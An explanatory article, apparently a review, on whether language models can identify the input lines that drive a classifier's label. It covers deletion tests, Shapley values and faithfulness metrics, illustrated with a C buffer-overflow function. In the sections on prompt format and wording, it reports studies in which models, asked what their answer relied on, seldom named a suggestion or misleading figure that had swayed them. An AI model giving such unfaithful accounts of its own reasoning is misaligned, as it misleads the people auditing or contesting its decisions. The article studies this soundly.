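# Can language models identify the input lines that drive a model's decision?

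## What does it mean for a line to drive a model's decision?

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input. It may mark a piece of code as vulnerable or safe, or a film review as positive or negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a person cannot read their internal computations as reasons. People who work with them therefore often want to know only which lines, sentences or words of an input led to its label. One way to find out is to ask a language model, which may be the classifier itself or a second model. Anyone who can run the classifier can then test the answer by changing the input and looking at the new output.

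### A function and its score

The following C function copies a user's name into a buffer, a block of memory that here holds 64 bytes.

```c
1  int save_name(const char *src, size_t n) {
2      char buf[64];
3      log_debug("copying name");
4      memcpy(buf, src, n);
5      log_debug("name copied");
6      return store(buf);
7  }
```

The flaw is in line 4. `memcpy` copies `n` bytes into the buffer, and nothing ensures that `n` is 64 or less, so an attacker who controls `n` can write past the end. Suppose a classifier takes this text as input and returns a *score* of 0.9, its estimate of the probability that the function is vulnerable. Any score above 0.5 produces the label "vulnerable". A language model then receives the function and the label and is asked to name the lines that mattered most to the classifier.

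The *selector* is the language model, or any other method, used to identify the lines that drive the classifier's decision. It outputs a *line selection*, which is a set or ranked list of *input units*. The units here are lines, but in work on ordinary text they are usually sentences or words. The classifier's *sensitivity* to a unit is how much removing or altering that unit changes the classifier's output. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the output depends on, and *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people or agrees with what human annotators marked.

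Suppose further that the classifier learned from old projects in which debug logging and security flaws tended to occur together. It returns 0.9 for any input that contains a call to `log_debug` and 0.1 for any other input. It labels this function correctly, but for a reason unrelated to memory. Real classifiers are less crude, but the line numbers in this example match a real case. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) shows a function that a trained detector correctly called vulnerable because of lines 3 and 5, although the flaw was on line 4.

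### Three sets of lines

The classifier depends on lines 3 and 5, but line 4 contains the flaw. A programmer justifying the label would probably cite lines 2 and 4, because the justification needs both the buffer's size and the unchecked copy. These sets are easy to confuse because "the lines that make this function vulnerable" can describe any of them.

Even the location of the flaw is hard to identify. Several well-known detectors treat the lines changed by a security patch as its location, but the natural patch here inserts a check on `n` above line 4 and leaves line 4 unchanged. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) lists 380 hand-checked exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions, and the patches modified only 37% of those statements. In 113 of the functions (56%), the patch touched none of the exploitable statements, and 58 patches only inserted code. *TraceVIC*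 (2026) treats flaws of this kind as the absence of a companion statement, such as a bounds check, a resource release or a lock guard, rather than as an error in an existing line. *SBVUL* also excluded four functions that contained no exploitable statement, because the missing statement had its effect in other functions. Nobody can point to a faulty line in such a function, yet a classifier that flags it has still responded to something in the text.

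A language model can locate flaws without any knowledge of a classifier. Pinzger and colleagues prompt a model for line numbers and require each line to be the statement that performs the unsafe operation. This task concerns the code, and the researchers distinguish their output from an explanation of a function-level decision. *X-LocVul* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its small language model explains the root cause of a flaw, in some conditions from a line that an earlier stage predicted, but the paper avoids the phrase "causal explanation" because the model performs no formal causal inference.

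### Why people want the answer, and why a rationale does not supply it

An engineer debugging the logging classifier needs to know about lines 3 and 5. If the answer pointed to line 4, the engineer would trust a detector that misses any buffer overflow in a function without logging.

Auditors have a related need to find biases they didn't think to measure. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that bias metrics only cover attributes chosen in advance, whereas an explanation can expose a dependence that nobody expected. If the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" affects a hiring recommendation, the explanation reveals a possible bias even if the auditor has no data on applicants' gender. They also cite a hospital that accepted only candidates with computer programming experience when it needed people to enter patient data,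 a problem that no standard fairness metric would have covered.

The stakes are higher for someone who wants to contest a decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case. With such an interpretation, a defendant could rebut every stated reason without addressing the factors that produced the prediction.

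A fluent rationale does not meet any of these needs by itself. Given the function above and the label "vulnerable", a competent language model will very likely cite the unchecked `memcpy`. That would correctly explain why the code is vulnerable, but not why the classifier labeled it that way. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that likewise treats a sound argument for the correct answer as independent of how a model reached its answer.

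Human approval of an explanation does not show that it identifies what drove the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an interpretation measures plausibility, because people who already understood the model would not need the interpretation. Human-made answer keys have the same problem, since they record what the model should have used. Jacovi and Goldberg also apply the warning to tests of whether explanations help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the classifier more when they saw content words highlighted and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection with the classifier's reasoning.

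Rationales about code have become very good by the usual standards. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers checked 210 explanations of code by the language model GPT-5.4. One rated 205 fully correct and the other 209. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports an average human rating of 1.942 out of 2 for the justifications that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave for its own verdicts. These ratings measure whether a text is right and useful about the code, so they would be the same whatever the classifier had relied on.

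One observation suggests that a rationale can simply follow the label. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to expand a code scanner's warnings. In the paper's initial assessment, the explanations implied a vulnerability even when the warning was a false alarm. The paper proposes telling the model to validate each warning first. That might catch false alarms, but it would not show what had triggered the scanner.

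Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that when a language model predicts a human choice and explains it persuasively, this does not show that the explanation reflects what produced the choice. For language models explaining their own outputs, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they have to assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

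### Removing one line at a time

The simplest proxy is to delete a line and run the classifier again. If x is the input and f(x) is the classifier's score for it, the *leave-one-out influence* of line i is

influence(i) = f(x) − f(x without line i)

A positive value means that the line raised the score, and a negative value means that it lowered the score, as a bounds check might in a competent vulnerability detector. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found many negative cases when they erased single words from film reviews. The review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" is labeled negative, and their classifier did better on it without the word "revelatory". A request for the most influential lines should therefore specify whether to include lines that pushed against the decision.

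For the function above, every line has a leave-one-out influence of 0, even though deleting line 3 (A) and line 5 (B) together lowers the score by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1. Deleting only A leaves B in place, so the score stays at 0.9 and the influence of A is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The influence of B is 0 for the same reason. The other five lines also score 0, because the classifier ignores them. An auditor who relied on leave-one-out influence alone would wrongly conclude that no line matters.

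Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrated this problem with a small network whose output stops rising once either of two inputs is on. When both are on, switching off just one doesn't change the output. They called this saturation and noted that the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in an input, is also zero once the output has stopped rising.

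### Sharing the credit

The *Shapley value* handles the case differently. It comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among members who contributed unequally. For lines of code, imagine starting from an empty input and adding the lines back one at a time in some order. Each line gets credit for the change in score at the moment it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

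Shapley(i) = average over all orders of [ f(lines before i, plus i) − f(lines before i) ]

The function's seven lines can be added in 5,040 orders. In half of them A comes before B, and adding it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so A's credit is 0.8. In the other half B is already present, so adding A doesn't change the score. A's average credit is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4. By symmetry B also gets 0.4, and every other line gets 0. The values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the full and empty inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, list this adding-up property among those that single out the Shapley value from other ways of dividing credit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, discuss the same case of two interchangeable parts, where leave-one-out gives each part zero and the Shapley value gives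 both an equal, non-zero share.

Leave-one-out needs one run per line, plus one on the original function. An exact Shapley value takes far more computation because it needs the score of every subset of lines, which means 128 runs for this function and about 8 × 10²⁸ for one of 96 lines, the median length in the sample of Pinzger and colleagues. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a sample of orders.

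The Shapley value doesn't make the other measures redundant either. We can compare the logging classifier with a second one that returns 0.9 when both logging calls are present and 0.1 otherwise.

| Measure | Either call suffices | Both calls are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when one call goes | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rise in score when one call joins an empty input | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fall in score when both calls go | 0.8 | 0.8 |
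| Shapley value of each call | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two classifiers behave in opposite ways when a single call is removed, yet their Shapley values are identical. In neither case would deleting a line with a value of 0.4 lower the classifier's output by 0.4. *MinShap* (2026) makes the general point that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it is redundant given all the others. The top row of the table shows whether a line is dispensable, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses the line at all.

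### Why there is no single answer

Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods differ only in how they remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the results. Each of these choices can change the list of influential lines.

Removal can mean deleting a line, blanking it or replacing it with something else. One way to replace lines is to average the model's score over realistic substitutes for the missing ones. If functions that call `memcpy` usually contain debug logging too, then keeping only the `memcpy` call on line 4 raises the logging classifier's expected score, so line 4 gets credit even though the classifier never uses it. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this side effect and suggest other kinds of removal for people interested in the model's own mechanism.

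A line's influence also depends on which behaviour is measured. If removing a line lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.6 but the label remains "vulnerable", the line has an influence of 0.3 on the score and none on the label.

The answer also depends on how many lines are selected. No single deletion lowers the logging classifier's score, so all seven lines tie if only one is selected. If two are selected, A and B are the only pair whose deletion lowers the score. But if the two lines must instead preserve the score on their own, A and the `memcpy` line do as well as A and B. Deletion metrics score the selected lines by re-running the classifier, so these differences affect their results too.

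The technical choices reflect different ideas of relevance. According to *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), the question of which features matter, and in what sense, "has no single answer". Under the paper's strictest functional definition, a feature is irrelevant only if changing it never alters the output, whatever the other features are. Line A is therefore relevant despite its leave-one-out influence of 0, because deleting it once B is gone lowers the score by 0.8. Logging was statistically relevant in the old projects, where it carried information about which functions had flaws. But it was not causally relevant to the flaw, since removing it would change only the score and would not make the program any safer.

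The question of which lines are most influential therefore becomes definite once we specify the intervention, the output to measure and the number of lines to choose. For example, if we ask which two lines lower the logging classifier's score most when deleted together, the only answer is lines 3 and 5.

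## How is a language model asked to choose the lines?

Researchers have asked language models to identify influential lines, sentences and words in several formats, and the format limits what an answer can express. The table gives invented examples of four common formats, using the `save_name` function and its label "vulnerable". In the last row, the language model is also the classifier, so it produces the label and the explanation together.

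| Format | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Give the numbers of the two lines that most influenced the label, strongest first. | 4, 2 |
| Score for every word | Score each word of line 4 from −1 to 1 for its effect on the label. | `memcpy` 0.8, `buf` 0.3, `src` 0.1, `n` 0.5 |
| Redacted copy | Copy the function, replacing whatever the label depended on with [REDACTED]. | The same function, with [REDACTED] in place of line 4 |
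| Closing statement | Label this function. On a last line, name the lines your label relied on, or write "none". | Vulnerable. Relied on: line 4. |

### What each format can express

A ranked list shows the order of the lines' importance but not how much each line mattered. The reply "4, 2" could mean that line 4 mattered slightly more than line 2 or a hundred times more. A ranked list also doesn't show how lines interact. The reply "3, 5" would be correct both for the logging classifier, where either call is enough, and for a classifier that needs both calls.

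A list of fixed length also leaves no room for "none of these". In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families rate the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5 and name the three risk categories that had most influenced the rating. Each prompt contained only three or four risky passages, so the models had little choice about the third category. Deleting the passage in that category changed the rating in only about 22% of trials on average.

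Scoring every word lets a model show how much each word mattered and in which direction, or give all zeros if none did. In practice the scores are coarse. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to score each word of 100 film reviews to three decimal places. The reviews averaged 18.2 words but only 2.72 different scores when the model wrote the scores before its label, and 5.69 when it wrote them afterwards. Many scores were round numbers such as 0.5. Because so many words tied, the researchers broke ties at random to decide the order in which to delete words.

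The meaning of a score can be unclear too. Huang and colleagues asked the model to score each word's importance, but on a scale from −1 for negative sentiment to 1 for positive sentiment. In a review that praised a film's portrait of a conflicted soldier, the word "conflicted" scored −0.5 under one prompt and 0.8 under the other. The first score may reflect the word's tone and the second its importance. Like Shapley values, separate scores also miss interactions between parts of the input.

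In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) told models to redact the important words of a text so that its sentiment could no longer be determined. The redacted copy shows which words the model claims are important as a set. For the logging classifier, a copy without lines 3 and 5 would correctly show that the two calls matter together, but not that either one is enough. The format doesn't require the model to rank the words or limit how many it can redact, so a model could pass the test by redacting the whole text, which would be a useless explanation. Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

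They also asked for minimal edits that would reverse the label, such as changing the degree on a rejected candidate's résumé from biology to computer science. Unlike a selection of existing lines, an edit can indicate that the label depended on something missing from the input. For a competent vulnerability detector, the natural edit to `save_name` would add a bounds check.

A closing statement is free text, so a model could write "line 3 or line 5, either is enough". It can also write "none". Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, had models end their answers with a line that began "RELIED ON" and named any supplied information the answer depended on. They needed another language model to interpret these statements. Some statements from a small model only copied a tag from the input, and the judging model did not count them as attributions.

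Models may also not use the option of "none" well. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had determined their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

### Counting and naming the lines

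Researchers often fix the number of lines, k, because deleting ten lines will usually change a score more than deleting two. However, the true number of lines that drive the decision may differ from k. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations limited to one word, but also uses prompts that allow any number because several words may interact. A fixed k can also leave out influential passages. In a small exploratory test of GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues had the model rank every risk category for 40 prompts. Deleting the passage for the third-ranked category changed the rating in 20% of trials on average, while deleting the passage for the fourth, which a list of three would omit, changed it in 67%.

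The researcher can number the units in advance or let the language model quote them. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) numbered the sentences in transcripts of mathematics lessons and asked nine language models to pick the ten sentences that most influenced a rating of the teacher's feedback. Numbering kept the models from altering the sentences and ensured that every method chose from the same units.

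Some of the language models' replies contained numbers that matched no sentence, and others contained fewer than ten numbers. The system retried up to ten times, but Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 3 235B still typically returned too few sentences, while Llama 3.1 8B returned slightly more than requested on average. A short list removes less text in a deletion test, which tends to make the selector look worse. A program can easily check the count and reject duplicates and numbers out of range.

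Quotations fail in other ways. `log_debug` occurs on two lines of `save_name`, so a selector that quotes only the function's name leaves its choice unclear. A selector may also merge two lines or invent a plausible one. An exact text search catches invented lines, but it also rejects a real line with one changed space. Redacted copies need a similar check, because a model that rewrites the whole input can change words it was supposed to leave alone.

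A model's answer is least closely tied to the input when the model names the deciding factors in its own words. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 prompt formats, of which 12 allowed any wording and one supplied a fixed list of names. They repeated each request and measured the share of the three positions where the text changed. This share fell from 0.929 with free wording to 0.235 with fixed names in a task that matched clients with financial advisors, and from 0.858 to 0.240 in the risk-rating task. Much of the drop may occur because a fixed list rules out paraphrases, which count as changes under free wording. A stable answer can also be wrong every time, and a model given a fixed list can still name a category that does not appear in the input.

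### Before or after the label

Each word a language model writes can depend on the words before it, so an explanation written before the label can influence the label. An explanation written after the label cannot, but the model can write it to suit the label.

In the film-review study, ChatGPT was right 92% of the time when it gave only a label, 88% when it gave the label and then the word scores, and 85% when it gave the scores first. The study used 100 reviews, so these gaps are only three or four reviews each and the ranking is uncertain. Asking for an explanation could affect the label even when the label came first, because the model had already read the whole prompt. Huang and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt effectively changes the model, so when they deleted words from a review and ran the classifier again, they kept the full prompt and discarded the new explanation.

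Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, provide broader evidence from models that read both text and images. They asked eight open-weight models either for an answer alone or for an answer and a report on how it depended on the inputs. Asking for the report lowered task performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points. In a graph problem where the models had both text and image, the median loss was 18.4 points. When the models named a film's genres from either its plot summary or its poster, the two prompts led to different answers for a median of 59.8% of inputs, although even one added or dropped genre counted as a difference. An explanation requested along with the label may therefore describe a decision that the classifier would not have made without the request.

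Asking for the lines in a separate message, after the model has given its label, does not affect that label. If the message is in the same conversation, the selector can read the earlier answer and any reasoning written with it, whereas in a fresh conversation it sees only what the researcher supplies. The deletion test always needs a fresh conversation, as Madsen and colleagues explain, because a model that has just edited a résumé to obtain a "yes" may answer "yes" simply because the earlier request was for a "yes".

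### Judging the code instead of the classifier

Suppose a second classifier responds only to unchecked copies and, like the logging classifier, labels `save_name` "vulnerable". A separate selector that receives only the function and the label gets the same request for both classifiers, so it has no basis for answering "3, 5" for one and "4" for the other. It can still judge which lines matter to the task, and the replies in the table are judgments of this kind.

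Showing the selector the classifier's score doesn't help if both classifiers return 0.9. Scores for altered copies of the input would help. If the score stays at 0.9 without line 4 but drops to 0.1 without lines 3 and 5, that points to the logging calls. But then the selector is reading the result of a deletion test that someone has already run.

A language model might have more information to use when it explains its own label, but many prompts are not about the model's decision. In their word-list prompt, Madsen and colleagues ask for the words most important "for determining the sentiment" of a text. The prompt contains no label, so anyone who can read a film review could answer it. They also tried prompts that referred to what "you" or "a human" would decide, because "you" might matter if a model can represent its own behaviour. With Llama2-70B, the change had little effect on how often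 the explanations passed the test.

More direct evidence comes from Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*. They deleted single words from a model's written reasoning and recorded the cases where its most likely next word changed. Deleting "and", for example, changed it from "complete" to "significant". For each of these words, they then showed the model its original text with the word marked and asked whether deleting it would change the next word. The correct answer was always yes, but four models answered no for between 10.7% and 79.7% of the words, depending on the model and the dataset.

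Two outside language models and human annotators gave largely the same verdicts as the model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with these outside judges ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. The outside judges agreed with one another slightly more, at 0.60 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for using the model as a judge of relevance. It also suggests that the model judged whether a word looked relevant, not whether the word drove its decision. The outside judges could not observe the model's computation, so their shared errors probably came from judging words by how relevant they looked.

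The test was hard, though, because "complete" (14.4%) and "significant" (12.1%) had such similar probabilities that a small change could reverse their order. A line that decides a label may be easier to recognise.

### The wording of the question

One way to direct a model towards its own decision is to ask what influenced its answer, rather than what could have. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) tests this difference on two Claude models with 30 numerical questions. Each question included a misleading figure, such as 54 million for the population of Senegal, when the true figure is about 18 million. When the prompt asked what could bias the estimate, the models named the misleading figure almost every time. When the prompt asked what had actually changed the estimate, they named the figure in 8.9% of trials if they reported before answering and 5.0% if they reported afterwards.

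The "could" question reveals little about influence, because "yes" is correct even if the model ignored the figure. Reports about what did change the estimate were somewhat informative. The models named the figure in 41.7% of the 24 trials where their estimate had moved clearly towards it, and in 4.5% of the other 336. This evidence is limited, because the figure had a clear effect in only 8 of the 60 combinations of question and model, and in seven of those the model's typical answer was the supplied number itself.

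Javadov and colleagues tested wording more thoroughly. Their models saw either a film's plot summary or its poster and predicted which genres they would name if they had both. The standard prompt included a statement that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing item would add nothing. In two large open-weight models, removing that statement raised the median rate of predicted changes from 10.3% to 32.0%. A version that described a repeated answer and a changed one as equally expected produced 17.6%. The answers actually changed for a median of 68.8% of inputs, more than twice the highest of these rates. In two tasks where text and image carried the same information, the models predicted almost no changes under any of the five wordings, although some of their answers did change.

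Stating the deletion criterion explicitly has not solved the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told an untrained model to name information only if its answer would change without it. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.51, where guessing scores 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential items that the model names and the share of non-influential items that it leaves out. Pawar and colleagues tried four more elaborate procedures, including one where the model imagined changes to the input and another where it criticised and revised its first ranking. None consistently brought the rankings closer to the measured effects of changing each feature.

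## How is a choice of lines scored against the classifier's behaviour?

A *deletion test* checks a selection of lines by removing them, rerunning the classifier and measuring how much its output changes. The size of the change is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how much text was removed and how the classifier combines its evidence, as well as on how well the selector chose. Researchers therefore compare it with the effects of other changes to the same input.

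### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most deletion tests use two measures from a benchmark of seven text datasets, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, released together with human-marked evidence for each label. If x is the input, r is the selection and f is the classifier's score for the label it gave to x, then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

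Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier's confidence drops when the selected lines are removed. Sufficiency is low if its confidence stays nearly the same when it is given only those lines, so lower values are better despite the name.

Suppose a classifier gives an eight-line function a score of 0.92 and labels it "vulnerable", as it does for any score above 0.5. A selector names lines 3 and 6. The lines all have similar lengths, and the classifier gives these scores to altered copies:

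| Input | Score | Fall from 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Without lines 3 and 6 (the selection) | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Only lines 3 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Without a random pair, on average | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Without lines 3 and 5 (the worst-case pair) | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Empty input | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The selection has a comprehensiveness of 0.37 and a sufficiency of 0.12. The selected lines alone produce nearly the full score, but the rest of the function still scores 0.55 without them, which suggests redundancy. Here the classifier can reach its label from either line 3 or lines 5 and 6 together, with line 5 contributing more than line 6. The selector found line 3 but missed line 5.

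Both measures can be negative. DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, an attribution method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, its average sufficiency was −0.154, which means the classifier was, on average, more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole passage. A negative comprehensiveness means that confidence rose when the selected words were removed, which is unexpected if those words were the reason for the label.

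### Deletion curves

A test on two lines does not evaluate the rest of a ranked list. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the deletion for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. Other researchers remove one unit at a time until none remain. A *deletion curve* plots the score against the number of lines removed, and it drops early if the most influential lines are ranked first.

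Suppose the selector ranks the lines of the example 3, 6, 1, 5, followed by the other four. The scores after each successive deletion are 0.92, 0.55, 0.55, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Their average, 0.32, is the area under the deletion curve, and smaller is better. Papers on text more often report the average fall in score, 0.92 − 0.32 = 0.60, which they call the "area over the perturbation curve".

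Papers calculate this number differently. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) averages over the eight deletions alone, which gives 0.60. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) also includes the intact input, whose fall is zero, so its method would divide the same total by nine and give 0.54.

Bueno and colleagues used a different summary in their study of lesson transcripts. They removed the ten top-ranked sentences one at a time, recorded how much the rating changed at each step, and averaged the ten signed changes. If f₁ is the rating after one deletion, f₂ the rating after two, and so on, the sum of k changes is

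[f(x) − f₁] + [f₁ − f₂] + … + [fₖ₋₁ − fₖ] = f(x) − fₖ

Every intermediate rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the intermediate ratings cancel and the average is the total change divided by k.

For example, a rating might go from 4.0 to 4.6, 3.9, 4.5 and then 3.8. If falls count as positive, the changes are −0.6, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.7, and their average is 0.05. A rating that falls from 4.0 to 3.8 in four equal steps has the same average. Ignoring signs, the average change is 0.65 for the swinging rating and 0.05 for the steady one. The average fall from the original rating also differs, at −0.20 for the swinging rating and 0.125 for the steady one.

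Bueno and colleagues often observed such swings when they deleted sentences ranked by a language model and then re-scored the transcript with a separately trained classifier. Their average cannot capture these swings. It also doesn't test the ranking within the top ten, because deleting the same ten sentences in any order leaves the same text. Their highest average for a language model was 0.0388, for Qwen 3 235B, which corresponds to a total change of 0.39 points on a seven-point scale.

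### The empty input as a reference

Some classifiers confidently label an empty input. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments labeled an empty comment "no attack". The empty selection therefore looked almost perfectly sufficient for a harmless comment in which annotators had marked nothing. If a vulnerability classifier labels an empty file "safe", an empty selection would also look sufficient for every function it labels "safe".

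Carton and colleagues correct for this with the *null difference*, the gap between the scores for the full and empty inputs. In the notation above, their normalised measures reduce to

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

In both normalised measures, a negative fall counts as zero and the result is limited to the range from 0 to 1. Higher is better. In the eight-line example the null difference is 0.82, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.37 / 0.82 = 0.45 and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.12 / 0.82 = 0.85. If the classifier gives the empty input the same score as the full one, the null difference is zero and neither measure is defined.

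With this correction, the selections for "no attack" comments were barely more informative than an empty selection. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts the normalised forms because they allow a fairer comparison across models and tasks. Two very simple classifiers from Edin and colleagues show that normalisation does not make the comparison entirely fair.

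Two classifiers each add up fixed contributions from four words. The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first classifier, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Both score 1.0 on the full input and 0 on the empty one, so dividing by the null difference changes nothing. When the words are ranked perfectly and deleted in order, the first classifier's cumulative falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The second's are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The averages differ only because the first classifier spreads its reliance over more words.

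### Chance and the best possible selection

A *random baseline* runs the same deletion test on randomly chosen lines. The random lines should match the selected ones in number and length, because deleting a long function call removes more of the input than deleting a closing brace. Otherwise, a selector could beat chance by choosing long lines.

The eight-line example has 28 possible pairs of lines. Deleting the selected pair lowers the score by 0.37, deleting the worst-case pair lowers it by 0.72, and deleting any of the other 26 has no effect. The average fall for a random pair is therefore (0.37 + 0.72) / 28, or about 0.04. If that average had been 0.35, the selector's 0.37 would have been barely better than choosing at random.

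Bueno and colleagues matched their random deletions for sentence length. Deleting sentences according to Qwen 3 235B's own ranking changed the ratings by an average of 0.0388, against −0.0036 for random sentences. For Mistral Small, the figures were 0.0033 and 0.0016, so its ranking barely beat chance on this measure. Because the changes are signed, increases in some transcripts can offset decreases in others, so a random average near zero does not show that random deletions left the ratings unchanged.

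A chance baseline still doesn't show the highest score a selector could have achieved. Edin and colleagues searched every deletion order for short restaurant and business reviews and found that the highest possible average fall was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be near the maximum for the first classifier but far below it for the second.

With both reference points, we can express the example as a share of the attainable effect beyond chance:

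(0.37 − 0.04) / (0.72 − 0.04) = 0.33 / 0.68 ≈ 49%

The published normalisation by Edin and colleagues uses the lowest possible result as its floor instead of the random average. For pairs of lines in the example, that lowest result is 0, so the score would be 0.37 / 0.72, or 51%. The two normalisations would differ more for a classifier that loses confidence whenever any text is removed. This can happen because a function with lines removed may be unlike anything in the training data. A random baseline only partly corrects this problem with deletion.

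Zhou and Shah report figures for a film-review classifier that allow the same calculation. The average comprehensiveness over the deletion curve was 0.218 for random rankings, 0.327 for a simple gradient method, 0.682 for LIME and 0.740 for the best rankings that a search found. The gradient method achieved about 21% of the attainable improvement over random rankings, and LIME about 89%. The search optimised comprehensiveness and sufficiency together and did not try every ranking, so the true maximum may be higher and these shares lower.

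Trying every set of lines is rarely possible. Eight lines have 28 pairs, but a 100-line function has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Researchers use *beam search* instead. It deletes each unit in turn, keeps the few deletions that lower the score most, adds one more unit to each, and repeats. With five candidates at each step, this took Edin and colleagues about a minute for a 100-word text. Classifiers of news articles needed 1,000 candidates for a stable result, perhaps because some words had an effect only when several were deleted together.

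The extra computation needed for normalising matters most when someone compares classifiers or interprets a single score. On the news articles, normalising the average falls greatly changed the ranking of classifiers, with a rank correlation of only 0.25 between the old and new rankings. The ranking of attribution methods for a given classifier hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.90. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies from leading venues that compared unnormalised scores across models.

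The score is undefined in some cases. For example, if the selector may name only one line for the logging classifier, the random average and the best possible fall are both zero, so the share is 0 / 0.

### When only the label is available

All of these measures need a score that changes in small steps. Many commercial language models give users a label but no probability for it, so Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT state its confidence as a number. This worked poorly. One of their measures correlates each word's importance with the fall in confidence when that word alone is removed. Leave-one-out influence is defined as that fall, so it should score 1.0, but it scored 0.00 under one prompt and −0.02 under another. The stated confidence usually didn't change when a single word was removed, so most words tied and their order was random.

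The alternative is to score a selection 1 if deleting it flips the label and 0 if not. The average over many inputs is the *flip rate*. In the eight-line example, deleting lines 3 and 6 leaves the classifier's score at 0.55. The label is still "vulnerable", so the selection scores 0 despite a comprehensiveness of 0.37. Deleting lines 3 and 5 flips the label, so that selection scores 1.

One variant measures how much of a ranked list must be deleted before the label flips. With the ranking 3, 6, 1, 5, the label flips at the fourth deletion, when half of the function's lines are gone. Another variant deletes only the top-ranked unit, which Zhou and Shah consider too strict for redundant inputs. Their example is a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective doesn't change the label.

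Researchers can also let the classifier decline to give a label. Madsen and colleagues let their models answer "unknown" as well as "positive", "negative" or "neutral". A selection passed if the model had classified the original text correctly but could no longer classify the redacted copy. They discarded texts that the model had got wrong. Otherwise, a model that misread a positive review as negative could be asked to edit the review to make it negative, and pass without changing anything. This restriction is reasonable, but it excludes the mistakes that an engineer may most want to explain.

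Flip rates don't measure how much text a selection removes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which has models edit a text to reverse the label they gave it, measures the size of each edit separately. It found a correlation of 0.87 between flip rate and model size.

### Testing a single item

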